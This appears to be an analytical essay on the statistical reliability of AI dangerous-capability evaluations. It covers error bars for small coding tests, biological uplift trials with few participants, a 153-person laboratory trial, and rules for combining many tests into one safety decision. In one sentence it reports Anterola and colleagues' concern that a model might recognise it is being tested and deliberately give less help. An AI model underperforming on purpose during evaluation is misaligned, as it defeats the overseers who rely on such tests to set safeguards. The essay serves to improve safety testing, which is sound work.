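The usual interval of two standard errors either side of the score relies on the central limit theorem, by which averages of many independent results follow a bell-shaped normal distribution. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends this method for language model tests, assuming they have many questions.

Many safety tests have too few questions for the usual 95% confidence interval, which relies on the central limit theorem (CLT), to be reliable. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) simulated tests with 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions, using models with known success rates, and measured how often each type of interval contained the true rate. The usual 95% interval contained it only 92.5% of the time on 100-question tests, and less often on smaller ones.

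The method has two weaknesses. It assumes that chance errors are symmetric, but a model with a true rate of 5% has much more room to score too high than too low. It also estimates the standard error from the score itself, and that estimate shrinks as the score approaches 0% or 100%. If a model fails all 20 tasks on a test, the formula gives a standard error of √(0 × 1 / 20), which is zero. The interval then runs from 0% to 0%, which wrongly rules out any chance that the model could succeed.

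Zero is the most reassuring score in a rule-out test, but if a model fails all 20 attempts, the exact 95% confidence interval for its success rate still extends from 0% to about 17%. If the developer had set a cutoff of 10%, this result would not rule out a true rate above it.

Bowyer and colleagues recommend either of two alternatives. The Wilson interval is

(p̂ + z²/2n ± z × √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

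where p̂ is the observed success rate and z is 1.96 for 95%. It pulls the estimate slightly towards 50% and never collapses to zero width. The other option is Bayesian: start by treating every true rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely, then update on the results. This produces a Beta distribution with parameters 1 + successes and 1 + failures, and the interval is its middle 95%. Both take a line or two of code. Bowyer and colleagues consider the exact interval too cautious, because it usually contains the true rate more often than it promises.

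For Opus 4's 15 successes in 46 attempts, the methods give:

| Method | 95% interval |
|---|---|
| Usual normal approximation | 19.1% to 46.2% |
| Exact | 19.5% to 48.0% |
| Wilson | 20.9% to 47.0% |
| Bayesian | 20.9% to 47.1% |

The 20% cutoff is inside two of these four intervals. If a policy relied only on whether the interval included the cutoff, the result would depend on the analyst's choice of method, so the policy would need to specify the method in advance.

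### Ten runs are not ten times as many tasks

Anthropic ran the coding test ten times, for a total of 420 attempts, and averaged the results. Miller explains why it would be wrong to use 420 as the sample size in the standard error formula.

A score varies for two reasons. Some tasks are harder than others, so a different set of tasks would give a different result. The same model can also solve a task on one run and fail it on the next. Let xᵢ be the model's long-run success rate on task i. For n tasks with K runs each, the variance of the average score is

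(Var(x) + E[xᵢ(1 − xᵢ)] / K) / n

Var(x) is the variance between tasks, and the second term is the average variance between runs of the same task. More runs per task shrink only the second term, while more tasks shrink both. With one run per task, the two terms add up to p × (1 − p), which gives the simple formula.

In Miller's example, the tasks are spread evenly from ones the model never solves to ones it always solves. The variance between tasks is then 1/12 and the variance between runs is 1/6. For this mix of tasks, the formula gives:

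| Design | Standard error | Equivalent number of tasks run once |
|---|---|---|
| 42 tasks, one run each | 7.7 points | 42 |
| 42 tasks, ten runs each | 4.9 points | 105 |
| 42 tasks, unlimited runs | 4.5 points | 126 |
| 420 tasks, one run each | 2.4 points | 420 |

Running the test ten times is worthwhile, but it gives the precision of a single run on 105 tasks rather than 420, and further runs add almost no precision. Even with unlimited runs, the developer would wrongly judge a model with a true rate of 55% to be below the cutoff about 13% of the time.

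Opus 4 was probably below the coding cutoff, but how certain this is depends on how much its chance of success varied between problems. If the model either always solved a given problem or never did, the ten runs added no information beyond the first, and a model exactly at the cutoff would score 39.5% or lower about 9% of the time. With Miller's even spread of difficulty, this falls to about 2%. If every problem were equally hard for the model, it would almost never happen. Anthropic published the average without the results for each problem, which would have shown which case was closest. The conclusion for Sonnet 4 is more secure.

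A developer might try to avoid variation between runs by lowering the model's temperature, the setting that controls how random its answers are. At zero, the model gives more or less the same answer every time. Miller advises against doing this just to reduce noise, and gives the example of a true-or-false test where the model's chance of being right is spread evenly from 0% to 100% across the questions. At zero temperature, the model always gets right the questions it would usually get right, and always misses the rest. The variation between runs disappears, but the variance between questions triples, from 1/12 to 1/4. The total variance is the same as for a single run at the normal temperature, but repeating the test can no longer reduce it.

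Comparing a model with an older one can be more precise than comparing it with a fixed number, if both are tested on the same tasks. If the two models tend to fail the same tasks, an unlucky choice of tasks lowers both scores, and much of the error cancels in the difference between them. For this reason, Miller recommends analysing the difference task by task. A developer whose cutoff is the score of an older, safer model should therefore rerun that model on the new tasks instead of reusing its old score.

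### A sample of tasks, or all of them

This analysis treats the 42 problems as a sample from a much larger set of possible problems. One could object that they are not a sample, because Anthropic used every valid problem in the benchmark that met its time requirement.

Statisticians handle this with a finite-population correction. When someone samples n tasks without replacement from a pool of N and only cares about the score on that pool, the variance from choosing tasks is multiplied by roughly 1 − n/N. If n equals N, that variance is zero and only the variation between runs remains. With Miller's spread of difficulty, the standard error for the coding test would then be about 2 points, and Opus 4 would be more than five standard errors below the cutoff.

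Which view is right depends on what the developer wants to conclude. Anthropic used these 42 bug reports to judge whether a model could do a wide range of software tasks that take a person two to eight hours. The reports matter only as a sample of those tasks, since most of the bugs were fixed years ago. The sample isn't random, because all the reports come from public Python projects, so the standard error is only a lower bound on the uncertainty.

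The deduplication test is a more extreme case, because all 46 attempts were at the same task. They give a decent estimate of how often Opus 4 can do that task, but they are only one data point about software engineering in general.

Tasks can also resemble each other, which makes a test less informative than its size suggests. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured the effect on two benchmarks. If m tasks come from each source, the variance grows by a factor of roughly

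1 + (m − 1) × ρ

where ρ is the correlation between results from the same source. On a set of school maths problems, where each template produces many versions with different names and numbers, ρ was about 0.74. The typical chance error on 100 problems from 100 templates was 2.7 points. With the same number of problems from only ten templates, it was 9.2 points.

Clustering had a much smaller effect on SWE-bench Verified. Qiu used public results from 129 AI systems and found that scores on 40 randomly chosen tasks typically varied by 7.1 points. This rose to 9.0 points when the 40 tasks came from two of the benchmark's twelve code repositories, making the score about as precise as one from 26 random tasks. Anthropic's hard problems come from the same twelve repositories. If they were spread fairly evenly across them and the correlation was similar, clustering would have increased the variance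 by less than a tenth. The increase could be much larger for a test built from a handful of simulated company networks, because every task on a network shares its layout and weak points.

### Near the cutoff in factories and in later models

Manufacturers have a similar problem when they approve parts. A common measure, the process capability index, compares the distance between the average output and the nearest tolerance limit with the variation in output. Buyers often require an index of at least 1.33, which means the limit is at least four standard deviations from the average. They usually estimate the index from 20 to 50 measurements and treat the estimate as exact.

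Jiang and Yang (2026) proved in *Finite-Sample Decision Instability in Threshold-Based Process Capability Approval* that when a process's true index equals the threshold, its chance of approval tends to 50% as the sample grows. More measurements only narrow the band around the threshold in which the verdict is unreliable. The band's width is proportional to 1/√n, where n is the sample size, so halving it takes four times as much data. The same applies to the coding test. With 42 tasks each run once, the chance that a score falls on the wrong side of the cutoff exceeds 10% for true success rates between roughly 40% and 60%. With 168 tasks, this band would run from about 45% to 55%.

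Jiang and Yang also looked at 880 dimensions of real manufactured parts, with 32 measurements of each. They resampled each set of measurements 5,000 times and counted how often the verdict flipped. The verdict almost never flipped for most dimensions, because their index was far from the 1.33 cutoff. But it flipped in more than 20% of resamples for about 8% of dimensions, and in more than 30% for about 5%. Even a stable verdict can be wrong if the original measurements were unrepresentative.

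In a follow-up paper, *A Hybrid Statistical Learning Framework for Capability-Based Decision Support in Manufacturing*, Jiang and Yang (2026) propose replacing the yes-or-no verdict with an estimated probability that the true index is below the threshold. This probability shows how close the call was, but the buyer still has to decide how much risk to accept. The first paper suggests requiring a margin above the threshold, which is a type of confidence-bound rule.

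A factory can take some comfort from the fact that most of its parts are far from the threshold. An AI developer has less reason to, because each new model tends to be more capable than the last. Sooner or later one of them will land near the cutoff, and that is when the verdict matters most. The coding test shows this happening:

| Model | Average problems solved | Success rate | Points below the 50% cutoff |
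|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 16.6 of 42 | 39.5% | 10.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 18.4 of 42 | 43.8% | 6.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 20.4 of 45 | 45.3% | 4.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 21 of 45 | 46.7% | 3.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 21.24 of 45 | 47.2% | 2.8 |

The scores for Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.5 come from Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*. By the time Anthropic published it, the company had expanded the test from 42 problems to 45. The three added problems could have moved Opus 4.1's 43.8% to anywhere from 41% to 48%, depending on how many of them it solved.

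Anthropic reported in February 2026 that Opus 4.6 had remained below the cutoff. Its score was below the cutoff, but that is weak evidence about its true rate. With Miller's spread of difficulty, a model whose true rate was exactly at the cutoff would score that low about 27% of the time, or about 35% of the time if each problem were all-or-nothing. The result had little practical effect by then, because Anthropic had already put in place the security measures the test was meant to trigger.

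The coding test lasted longer than the other two and was still listed when Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.6 in February 2026. The Sonnet 4.5 card does not list the deduplication task, and the contents of Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Opus 4.5 include neither that task nor the biology questions.

Opus 4.5 also had a close result above a cutoff, scoring 0.604 on a set of AI research tasks where the cutoff was 0.6. Anthropic described this as "narrowly surpassing" the threshold. The 0.004 gap is far too small to show whether the model's true score is above the cutoff.

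## Small human trials and the effects they miss

The coding test measures what a model can do by itself. Most thresholds for biological misuse concern how much more a person could do with the model's help, and developers measure that with uplift trials. They recruit people, give some of them access to the model, and compare the two groups' results. People are slower and more expensive to test than software, so the trials tend to be small. Anthropic's have mostly had between six and twelve people in each group.

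### How an uplift trial works

Anthropic's 2025 trial of Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 is a typical example. The company hired participants through two outside firms and put them in groups of eight to ten. Participants had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group could use only basic internet resources. The other groups could also use one of the two models, with its safeguards removed so that refusals would not hide its capabilities. Deloitte then graded every plan against a detailed rubric.

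The uplift ratio is the average score of people who had the model divided by the control group's average. The control group averaged 25%, the Opus 4 group 63% and the Sonnet 4 group 42%, giving ratios of 2.53 and 1.70. Anthropic had decided that a ratio of 2.8 or less would keep risk acceptable and that 5 or more would add significant risk. Opus 4 was under the lower cutoff, but Anthropic thought 2.53 was too close to 2.8 to rule out that the model had reached the capability threshold. This contributed to its decision to release Opus 4 with stronger safeguards.

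No model could have reached the upper cutoff of 5 in this trial, however dangerous it was. The control group averaged 25% and nobody can score more than 100%, so the ratio could not be higher than 4. Anthropic also listed a "raw uplift" of 0.8 as an alternative. If that means the gap between the two averages, it was impossible too, because the gap could not be more than 0.75. The largest possible ratio depends on how well the control group does, which a developer doesn't know when it sets the cutoff.

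### A ratio of two noisy averages

Chance affects both the numerator and the denominator of an uplift ratio, as it does with the impact ratio in hiring law. A model looks more dangerous if the control group happens to score low and safer if it happens to score high.

To work out how much chance matters, it helps to take the logarithm of the ratio, which turns the division into a subtraction. A small error e in an average m changes the logarithm of m by about e / m. The two groups are independent, so their variances add, and the standard error of the logarithm of the ratio R is approximately

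SE(ln R) ≈ √(s₁² / (n₁ × m₁²) + s₀² / (n₀ × m₀²))

Here m is a group's average score, s is the standard deviation of its members' scores (roughly, how far a typical score is from the average), and n is the number of people in the group. The subscript 1 marks the group with the model, and 0 marks the control group.

Suppose each group has ten people and a standard deviation equal to 40% of its average. The standard error of the log ratio is 0.4 × √(2/10), or about 0.18. Dividing and multiplying a measured ratio of 2 by e^(1.96 × 0.18), which is about 1.42, gives a 95% interval from about 1.4 to 2.8.

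The same formula works for an impact ratio. An employer with 100 applicants in each group and a selection rate of 30% gets a standard error of about 0.22, so ten graded plans per group are slightly more informative than 100 yes-or-no hiring decisions. But an employer of this size fails the four-fifths rule about 30% of the time even when it treats everyone alike.

Is 40% a realistic spread? Anthropic reported the three averages as 25% ± 13%, 63% ± 13% and 42% ± 11%, but did not state what the ± meant. If it was the standard deviation, the spread was 52% of the average in the control group and 21% in the Opus 4 group, so 40% is a reasonable middle figure. The ± could also be half the width of a 95% interval, or a standard error. The choice makes a large difference to the approximate 95% intervals for the two ratios, assuming nine people per group:

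| Meaning of ± | Opus 4 (ratio 2.53) | Sonnet 4 (ratio 1.70) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation | 1.8 to 3.6 | 1.2 to 2.5 |
| Half of a 95% interval | 1.4 to 4.4 | 0.9 to 3.0 |
| Standard error | 0.8 to 7.6 | 0.5 to 5.3 |

The last reading is unlikely, because it would require almost every participant in the control group to have scored near 0% or 100%. On all three readings, the Opus 4 interval includes the cutoff of 2.8, so Anthropic was right to treat that result as inconclusive. Anthropic also concluded that Sonnet 4 was below the threshold. The trial supports that conclusion well if the ± was a standard deviation, but on the second reading the ratio could still be above 2.8.

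### 1.82, 1.97 and the cutoff of 2

Anthropic runs a second trial for a higher threshold, which covers help to people who are already skilled. Biologists with PhD-level training write a protocol for reconstructing a virus. Graders score it and count how many of 18 possible critical failures it contains, any one of which would probably make the protocol useless. Before testing Opus 4.5 in 2025, Anthropic registered two results it would treat as an important signal: an uplift ratio above 2, or an average of fewer than 4.5 critical failures in the group with the model.

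The results for five models, as Anthropic first reported them, were:

| Model | People with the model / control group | Average score | Uplift ratio | Average critical failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | – | 0.403 | 1.32 | 9.57 |
| Claude Opus 4 | – | 0.498 | 1.82 | 8.36 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 10 / 11 | 0.668 | 1.97 | 5.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 / 6 | 0.52 | – | 6.6 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 12 / 6 | – | – | 4.3 |

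Opus 4.5's ratio of 1.97 was just below the first cutoff of 2. The people with the model averaged 0.668, which implies that the control group averaged about 0.339 and that the people with the model needed slightly more than 0.678. If one of the ten people with the model had scored about ten percentage points higher, the ratio would have reached 2. With the 40% spread, the interval around 1.97 runs from about 1.4 to 2.8.

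Grading also adds uncertainty. Three months later, Anthropic's card for Opus 4.6 listed the average for Opus 4.5 as 0.61, with no explanation beside the new figure. If both figures are for the same group and the control group's average did not change, the ratio falls from 1.97 to 1.80, below the ratio for Opus 4.

Measured uplift rose from 1.82 with Opus 4 to 1.97 with Opus 4.5, then fell with Opus 4.6. Anterola and colleagues object that these are small-sample estimates published without confidence intervals, and that both the approach to 2 and the later reversal may be noise. A rough calculation supports their objection. If Opus 4 and Opus 4.5 gave exactly the same uplift, two trials with ten people per group would still produce a gap at least this large about three-quarters of the time. To detect a real difference of that size with 80% power, Anthropic would need around 800 people in each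 of the four groups.

The drop to 0.52 for Opus 4.6 is a little more informative, but chance would produce a difference that large from the revised 0.61 more than a third of the time. The drop could also reflect the time the groups had, which was two days in the Opus 4 trial, four for Opus 4.5 and three for Opus 4.6. Anterola and colleagues add that a model might recognise that it is in a trial and give less help than it could. Trials this small can't distinguish between these explanations.

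Anthropic lowered the second cutoff from 4.5 critical failures to 1.8 between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. It said the new figure better represents the obstacles people would meet when turning a complex protocol into laboratory work. Opus 4.6 had 6.6 failures, too many to meet either cutoff. Anthropic's next result, 4.3 for Mythos Preview, would have counted as a signal under the old cutoff but did not under the new one.

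That verdict would have been fragile under the old rule. Twelve protocols with an average of 4.3 failures contain about 52 in total, against 54 at the old cutoff, so two or three more mistakes would have reversed the verdict. The new cutoff corresponds to fewer than 22 failures. Chance seems unlikely to close a gap of 30, so the important question is whether 1.8 failures per protocol is the right cutoff.

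### What ten people per group can detect

A pass curve can show how often a trial would put the ratio at or below a cutoff of 2. This one uses ten people per group and the 40% spread:

| True uplift ratio | Chance of a measured ratio of 2 or less |
|---|---|
| 1.5 | 95% |
| 1.8 | 72% |
| 2.0 | 50% |
| 2.2 | 30% |
| 2.5 | 11% |
| 3.0 | 1% |

A model that really multiplies scores by 2.2 has a 30% chance of passing as safe in the trial, and one that multiplies them by 2.5 still has about an 11% chance.

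The smallest effect a trial can reliably detect depends on what the developer wants to show. The easiest claim to establish is that the model helps at all, meaning that the true ratio is above 1. For a two-sided test at the 5% level with 80% power, the logarithm of the true ratio must be at least

(1.96 + 0.84) × 0.18 = 0.50

which corresponds to a ratio of about 1.65. It is closer to 1.7 after allowing for the fact that the developer has to estimate the spread from only twenty people. A model that improves people's scores by 40% would usually produce "no significant difference" in such a trial.

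Showing that a model is *below* a cutoff is harder. Suppose the developer wants a one-sided 95% upper bound below 2. With ten people per group, it has an 80% chance of getting one only if the true ratio is about 1.3 or less. If the true ratio is 1.6 or 1.7, the model is under the cutoff, but the trial probably won't show it.

How many people would it take to tell 1.8 from 2.2, with the cutoff at 2? The size of each group must be about

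n = 2 × z² × c² / d²

where c is the spread as a share of the average (0.4), d is the distance from the cutoff on the logarithmic scale (0.095, for the closer of the two ratios) and z again depends on the acceptable error. If the developer can accept a 20% chance of missing the 2.2 model, it needs about 25 people in each group. A 10% chance takes about 58, and a 5% chance about 95.

These numbers depend heavily on the spread, which a developer can only guess before its first trial. For the 5% standard, a spread of 30% reduces the requirement to about 54 people per group, and a spread of 50% raises it to about 149. Recruiting participants with similar skills would reduce the spread, but the result would then apply to a narrower set of people.

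Precision also depends on how the developer divides participants between the groups. The Mythos Preview trial had twelve people with the model and six in the control group. With the 40% spread, the six controls alone contribute a standard error of about 0.16. That is nearly as large as the standard error of the whole ten-against-ten design, so adding people to the Mythos group could not have made the ratio much more precise.

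Small trials can still detect very large effects, and Anthropic reported that the people using Mythos Preview wrote significantly better protocols than the control group did. But a trial with ten people per group usually can't measure an effect precisely enough to show whether it is above or below a cutoff of 2.

### Reading "no significant difference"

Collins and Morris found that significance tests often miss real hiring disparities when few people apply. Small uplift trials have the same problem, but in these trials a missed effect makes a model look safe.

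The card for Opus 4.6 also describes a trial in which twenty molecular biologists with PhDs wrote reports on novel biological workflows, some with the model and others with only the internet. Anthropic decided beforehand that a result would be worrying only if the groups differed significantly and at least some participants fully succeeded at the task. A smaller trial is less likely to meet the first condition, even when the model is just as dangerous.

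The group with the model scored about twice as high as the control group, but the experts did not broadly consider any single plan highly creative or likely to succeed. Anthropic also found no significant difference between people using Opus 4.6 and people using Opus 4.5. If those groups had about ten people each, the trial could reliably detect a difference only if the newer model raised scores by roughly 65% over its predecessor, so the finding is weak evidence that the two models are equally helpful.

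In a different test, ten biologists used Mythos Preview to plan a catastrophic biological scenario. Anthropic would have considered the result notable if even one plan had been both substantially improved by the model and credible to carry out, but none met both conditions. Requiring only one success is much more cautious than requiring a significant difference, but ten attempts is still very few. If the true success rate were 10%, there would be about a 35% chance that all ten participants failed. With zero successes in ten attempts, the exact 95% confidence interval for the success rate extends up to about 31%.

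Anthropic reported the null result of an earlier pilot carefully. In 2024, it had eight people try basic laboratory work, some with Claude and some with only the internet. *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (Anthropic, 2025) reports no sign of uplift but says the pilot was not strong evidence either way. Even the people without Claude did surprisingly well, which left little room for it to help. If the eight were split evenly and the outcome was success or failure, a statistically significant result would have required all four people with Claude to succeed and all four without it to fail.

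Null results also go out of date. Anterola and colleagues cite a controlled exercise from 2023 by the research organisation RAND, which found no statistically significant difference between attack plans written with and without a language model. In 2025 Anthropic used a similar design with much stronger models, and it regards the results as an important update.

### The 153-person laboratory trial

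*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) provides the best public evidence on whether models help novices in a real laboratory. It reports a randomised trial with 153 participants, which Anthropic helped sponsor after the inconclusive pilot. The trial was larger and more realistic than any of those above, but its main result is still easy to misread.

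The participants had little or no laboratory experience, and most were undergraduates. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they attended up to 39 four-hour sessions in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. After they had all received four hours of training in using language models, the researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The researchers let the other 76 use the internet but blocked their access to language models.

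They then had to work out how to do five laboratory tasks, with no protocols or human guidance. Together, the tasks approximated the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence, but used harmless materials. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

The main outcome, chosen in advance, was completing the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the harmless virus. Four of the 77 people with models succeeded (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without them (6.6%), so the ratio of success rates was 0.79. A one-sided test for a benefit from the models was far from significant (p = 0.759).

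The trial can't rule out that models double novices' success rate, so it doesn't establish that AI gives novices no help in making viruses. The 95% interval for the ratio of the success rate with a model to the rate with the internet alone runs from 0.24 to 2.62. If 6.6% of people can do the work with the internet alone, the interval is compatible with models reducing that figure to under 2% or raising it to about 17%. Anthropic uses a doubling as a warning sign in its virology trial. The trial does provide some evidence against a very large effect, because a true ratio near either end of the interval would fit the data less well than one near the middle.

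How can a trial with 153 people leave so much open? For yes-or-no outcomes, the standard error of the logarithm of the ratio is

√(1/a − 1/n₁ + 1/b − 1/n₀)

where a and b are the numbers of people who succeed in each group. Here a is 4 and b is 5, so the standard error is about 0.65. Almost all of that comes from 1/4 and 1/5, because when success is rare, precision depends on the number of successes and hardly at all on the number of failures. The ratio is less precise than one from a trial of twenty people with graded scores. Hong and colleagues were, however, measuring something much closer to the danger, since a well-written plan does not require anyone to keep cells alive.

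Hong and colleagues describe their trial as underpowered. They had expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the model group to complete the core tasks, and about 75 people in each group would have given them 90% power to detect that gap. The tasks turned out to be far harder than they expected, and only 6.6% succeeded without models. At that rate, they calculated, the trial had only about 36% power to detect a doubling of the odds of success (to a success rate of about 12%) and 73% power to detect a tripling (to about 17%).

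If models really made no difference, a trial would need about 365 people per group to have an 80% chance of putting a one-sided 95% upper bound below 2. That is nearly five times as many as Hong and colleagues had.

Most of the other results modestly favour the models. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of people with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without (p = 0.059). Among the people who attended at least 35 sessions, the difference was larger and statistically significant, but this was one of several comparisons, and the people who kept attending may not be typical. When the researchers divided the tasks into 22 steps, the model group was ahead at 21 of them. This is weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because the steps follow one another and the same people appear at each one.

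After the trial, Hong and colleagues also fitted a Bayesian model that combined all five tasks. It estimated that language models multiply the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62), with an 85.5% probability that they raise it at all. This analysis uses far more of the evidence than a count of the nine people who completed the core tasks, but it depends on how the researchers connected the tasks statistically. Its interval also includes 2, a doubling of the success rate.

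The same experiment therefore produced a main result of "no significant difference" and an 85.5% probability that the models helped. These are compatible, because the first means only that the main comparison did not provide strong evidence of a benefit. Neither shows that a model is safe. To show that, a developer would need the upper end of the interval to be below the level of uplift it considers dangerous, which reverses the usual burden of proof.

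The trial is also weak evidence about the worst case today. It used models from mid-2025, which are now far behind the best available. Many participants in the model group made limited use of them, and 40% never uploaded an image for analysis. On the other hand, the trial supplied the laboratory and materials. Hong and colleagues caution against treating their results as an estimate of worst-case risk.

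### One item among many

Anthropic says it considers more than a single ratio in these cases. For Opus 4.6, it described its test cutoffs as reference points and said the final decision rested on "the totality of the evidence". For Mythos Preview, it combined the trials with automated tests, tasks the model attempted alone, and sessions in which more than a dozen experts probed the model's knowledge.

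The difference between a ratio of 1.97 and one of 2.01 should not decide the conclusion by itself. Several weak pieces of evidence can support a strong conclusion if they would be wrong for different reasons. The trials also provide evidence besides the ratio, which matters because a model can double people's scores while leaving all of them well short of success. In the Opus 4 acquisition trial, every participant had at least one critical failure, and in the Mythos Preview virology trial, nobody wrote a complete protocol.

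The strength of the reply depends on how informative the other evidence still is. By the time Anthropic tested Opus 4.6, most of its automated tests for the higher biological threshold were saturated, and it relied mainly on uplift trials and expert judgement. The experts' median rating of Mythos Preview's help was 2 on a scale from 0 to 4. Anthropic would have treated the model as plausibly above the higher threshold if at least a third of them had given it a 4. None did, so the result was not close. But a panel of a dozen or so experts has the same basic limitation as a trial with ten people per group, and adding the opinion of such a small panel provides less certainty than a larger trial would.

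## Many tests and one decision

Developers rarely rely on a single test. Anthropic ran six biological tests on Opus 4 for one capability threshold and three more for the next one up, then had to decide whether the model had crossed either. The rule for combining the results into one decision can affect the error rate as much as the quality of the tests does.

### Any test, or all of them

A very cautious developer could add safeguards if the model scores above the cutoff on any test. Suppose a harmless model takes ten tests, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm. If the tests are independent, the chance of getting through all ten without one is 0.95 multiplied by itself ten times, or about 60%. The chance of at least one false alarm is therefore

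1 − 0.95^10 ≈ 0.40

If each of twenty independent tests had a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 64%. Similarly, a fair employer with many groups to compare tends to fail the four-fifths rule, because each comparison is another chance to fail by luck.

A developer could instead add safeguards only if the model is above the cutoff on every test. False alarms almost disappear, but a dangerous model now needs only one low score to pass as safe. With four independent tests of 80% power each, the chance that all four detect it is

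0.8^4 ≈ 0.41

Each test misses one dangerous model in five, but a rule that requires all four tests to flag a model would miss about three in five if the tests' errors are independent. To catch 80% of dangerous models under this rule, each test would need to catch about 95% of them.

Tests of the same model are rarely independent. A badly chosen prompt format, for instance, can lower several scores at once. The next table assumes normally distributed chance errors with the same correlation between every pair of tests:

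| Correlation between tests | Any of ten: harmless model triggers safeguards | All of four: dangerous model triggers safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 41% |
| 0.5 | 25% | 56% |
| 0.8 | 15% | 66% |
| 1 | 5% | 80% |

Correlation between tests reduces the errors under both rules, because tests that go wrong together create fewer separate chances for error. The developer also learns less from correlated tests, and ten perfectly correlated tests provide no more information than one.

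When Hong and colleagues planned their laboratory trial, they assumed a correlation of 0.40 between success in growing cells and success in producing the virus. They expected success rates for all three core tasks together of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them. If they had treated the tasks as independent, the same assumptions about each task would have given about 13% and 31%.

A rule between the two extremes often works better than either. If a developer requires three positive results out of ten independent tests, a harmless model triggers safeguards about 1% of the time, and a dangerous model that each test has an 80% chance of detecting triggers them almost always. If the test results have a correlation of 0.5, the figures are about 6% and 96%. Anthropic set this type of rule for its Mythos Preview expert panel, with a one-third threshold and a minimum of three top grades. But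 counting positive results makes sense only if the tests are roughly interchangeable, because a model that is dangerous in just one way may score high on just one test.

### Three out of four on LAB-Bench

LAB-Bench is a public set of multiple-choice questions about biological research. Anthropic tested Opus 4 on four of its tasks: interpreting scientific figures (FigQA), understanding protocols, manipulating DNA sequences and planning molecular cloning. The model would reach the threshold only if it matched or exceeded human performance on all four. It did so on three but scored well below the human baseline on FigQA, so it counted as below the threshold.

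The all-tests rule follows from the idea of a bottleneck. If an ability really is necessary for an attack, a model's failure at it is reassuring, no matter how well the model does at everything else.

Reading figures seems unlikely to be a bottleneck, because the threshold concerned people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, and many of them could read a chart for the model. The Frontier Model Forum warns that developers may identify the wrong bottlenecks, and that attackers could combine two models with complementary strengths. A model that fails one of four tests may therefore still be useful to attackers if a second model can make up for that weakness.

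Opus 4.5 showed the same pattern later in 2025. With an image-cropping tool, it scored 69% on FigQA, still below the human baseline. According to *Section 6*, an online summary of the Mythos Preview card, expert humans score 77.0%, and Opus 4.6 reached 75.1% with tools. On a test of 200 questions, the standard error would be about 3 points, so this 1.9-point gap could easily be chance. Mythos Preview then passed the human score both with and without tools.

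By that time the result no longer counted, because Anthropic had left the four tasks off its list of biological weapons tests for Opus 4.6. It explained that it had omitted tests that became saturated with Opus 4.5. If that explanation covers LAB-Bench, the company considered the test too easy to be informative even though the model was still below the threshold under its published rule.

Anthropic also seems to have required a model to exceed the lower cutoff on all six computational biology tasks before treating it as past the rule-out threshold. Opus 4.5 exceeded the cutoff on three tasks, and Anthropic described its performance as below the threshold. Opus 4.6 exceeded it on all six, and Anthropic said it had surpassed the threshold. If Anthropic did use this rule, a model that exceeded the cutoff on five tasks would still have counted as below the threshold. Neither this test nor LAB-Bench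 determined a verdict alone, and Opus 4 got stronger safeguards despite its FigQA score.

### One pathogen is enough

A test from SecureBio, a biosecurity research organisation, works the opposite way. The model has to design DNA fragments that would assemble into a dangerous virus and get past the screening that DNA suppliers use to catch such orders. It tries this for ten pathogens. When Anthropic tested Opus 4, the model needed to succeed with only one pathogen to reach the threshold, because that is all an attacker needs. Success meant producing viable designs that evaded multiple screening methods. Some of Opus 4's designs would assemble and some evaded screening, but none did both.

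A design that really would assemble and evade screening proves that the model can produce one, at least occasionally. Such a result isn't a fluke, so the 40% false alarm rate for ten tests doesn't apply here. An any-test rule therefore suits tests that a model is unlikely to pass through luck or a grading error. It works much less well when a positive result means only that a noisy score was a few points above a cutoff.

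Anthropic has since divided the threshold into two levels. In the version it applied to Opus 5 in July 2026, "high concern" means evading all the screening methods for at least one pathogen, and "low concern" means evading at least one method for all ten pathogens. Opus 5 evaded at least one method for seven of the ten, so it did not reach even the lower level.

Requiring success with all ten pathogens is odd, because a model that succeeded with each one 90% of the time would complete the full set only about 35% of the time. The 2025 wording called a result "close" if a model evaded at least one screening method and met most of the criteria for assembly, which Opus 5's seven successes would seem to satisfy. The change in wording had little practical effect, because Anthropic was already applying its protections against known biological weapons to the model. Anthropic also doubts that differences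 in scores on this test reflect real differences in the ability to evade screening.

### The best of thirty attempts

Developers can also turn many results into one by choosing which attempt to count. SecureBio's "creative biology" questions cover unusual ways to engineer harmless organisms, and Anthropic used them as a weak proxy for the ability to design new weapons. Opus 4's mean score was 0.45, but its score was 0.81 when Anthropic counted only the best of 30 attempts at each question.

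If a model has a probability p of answering a question correctly on one attempt, its chance of getting at least one correct answer in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k

If one correct answer in 30 attempts counts as solving a question, a model that answers correctly only 5% of the time has a 79% chance of solving it. Random guessing would solve nearly every question on a multiple-choice test with four options.

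Which score the developer should use depends on whether an attacker could recognise the correct answer. Anthropic preferred the mean here because the answers are hard to verify and an attacker would not know which of the 30 to trust. That seems right, since 30 mostly wrong ideas would be of little use to such an attacker.

Hacking is different, because an attacker can run an exploit on their own copy of the software and see whether it works. The best of k attempts is then a closer measure of the real danger, where k is the number of attempts the attacker can check. Laboratory work is somewhere in between. Someone could test a protocol by following it, but each trial might take weeks and use up scarce materials, so the best of three or five attempts is more realistic than the best of thirty.

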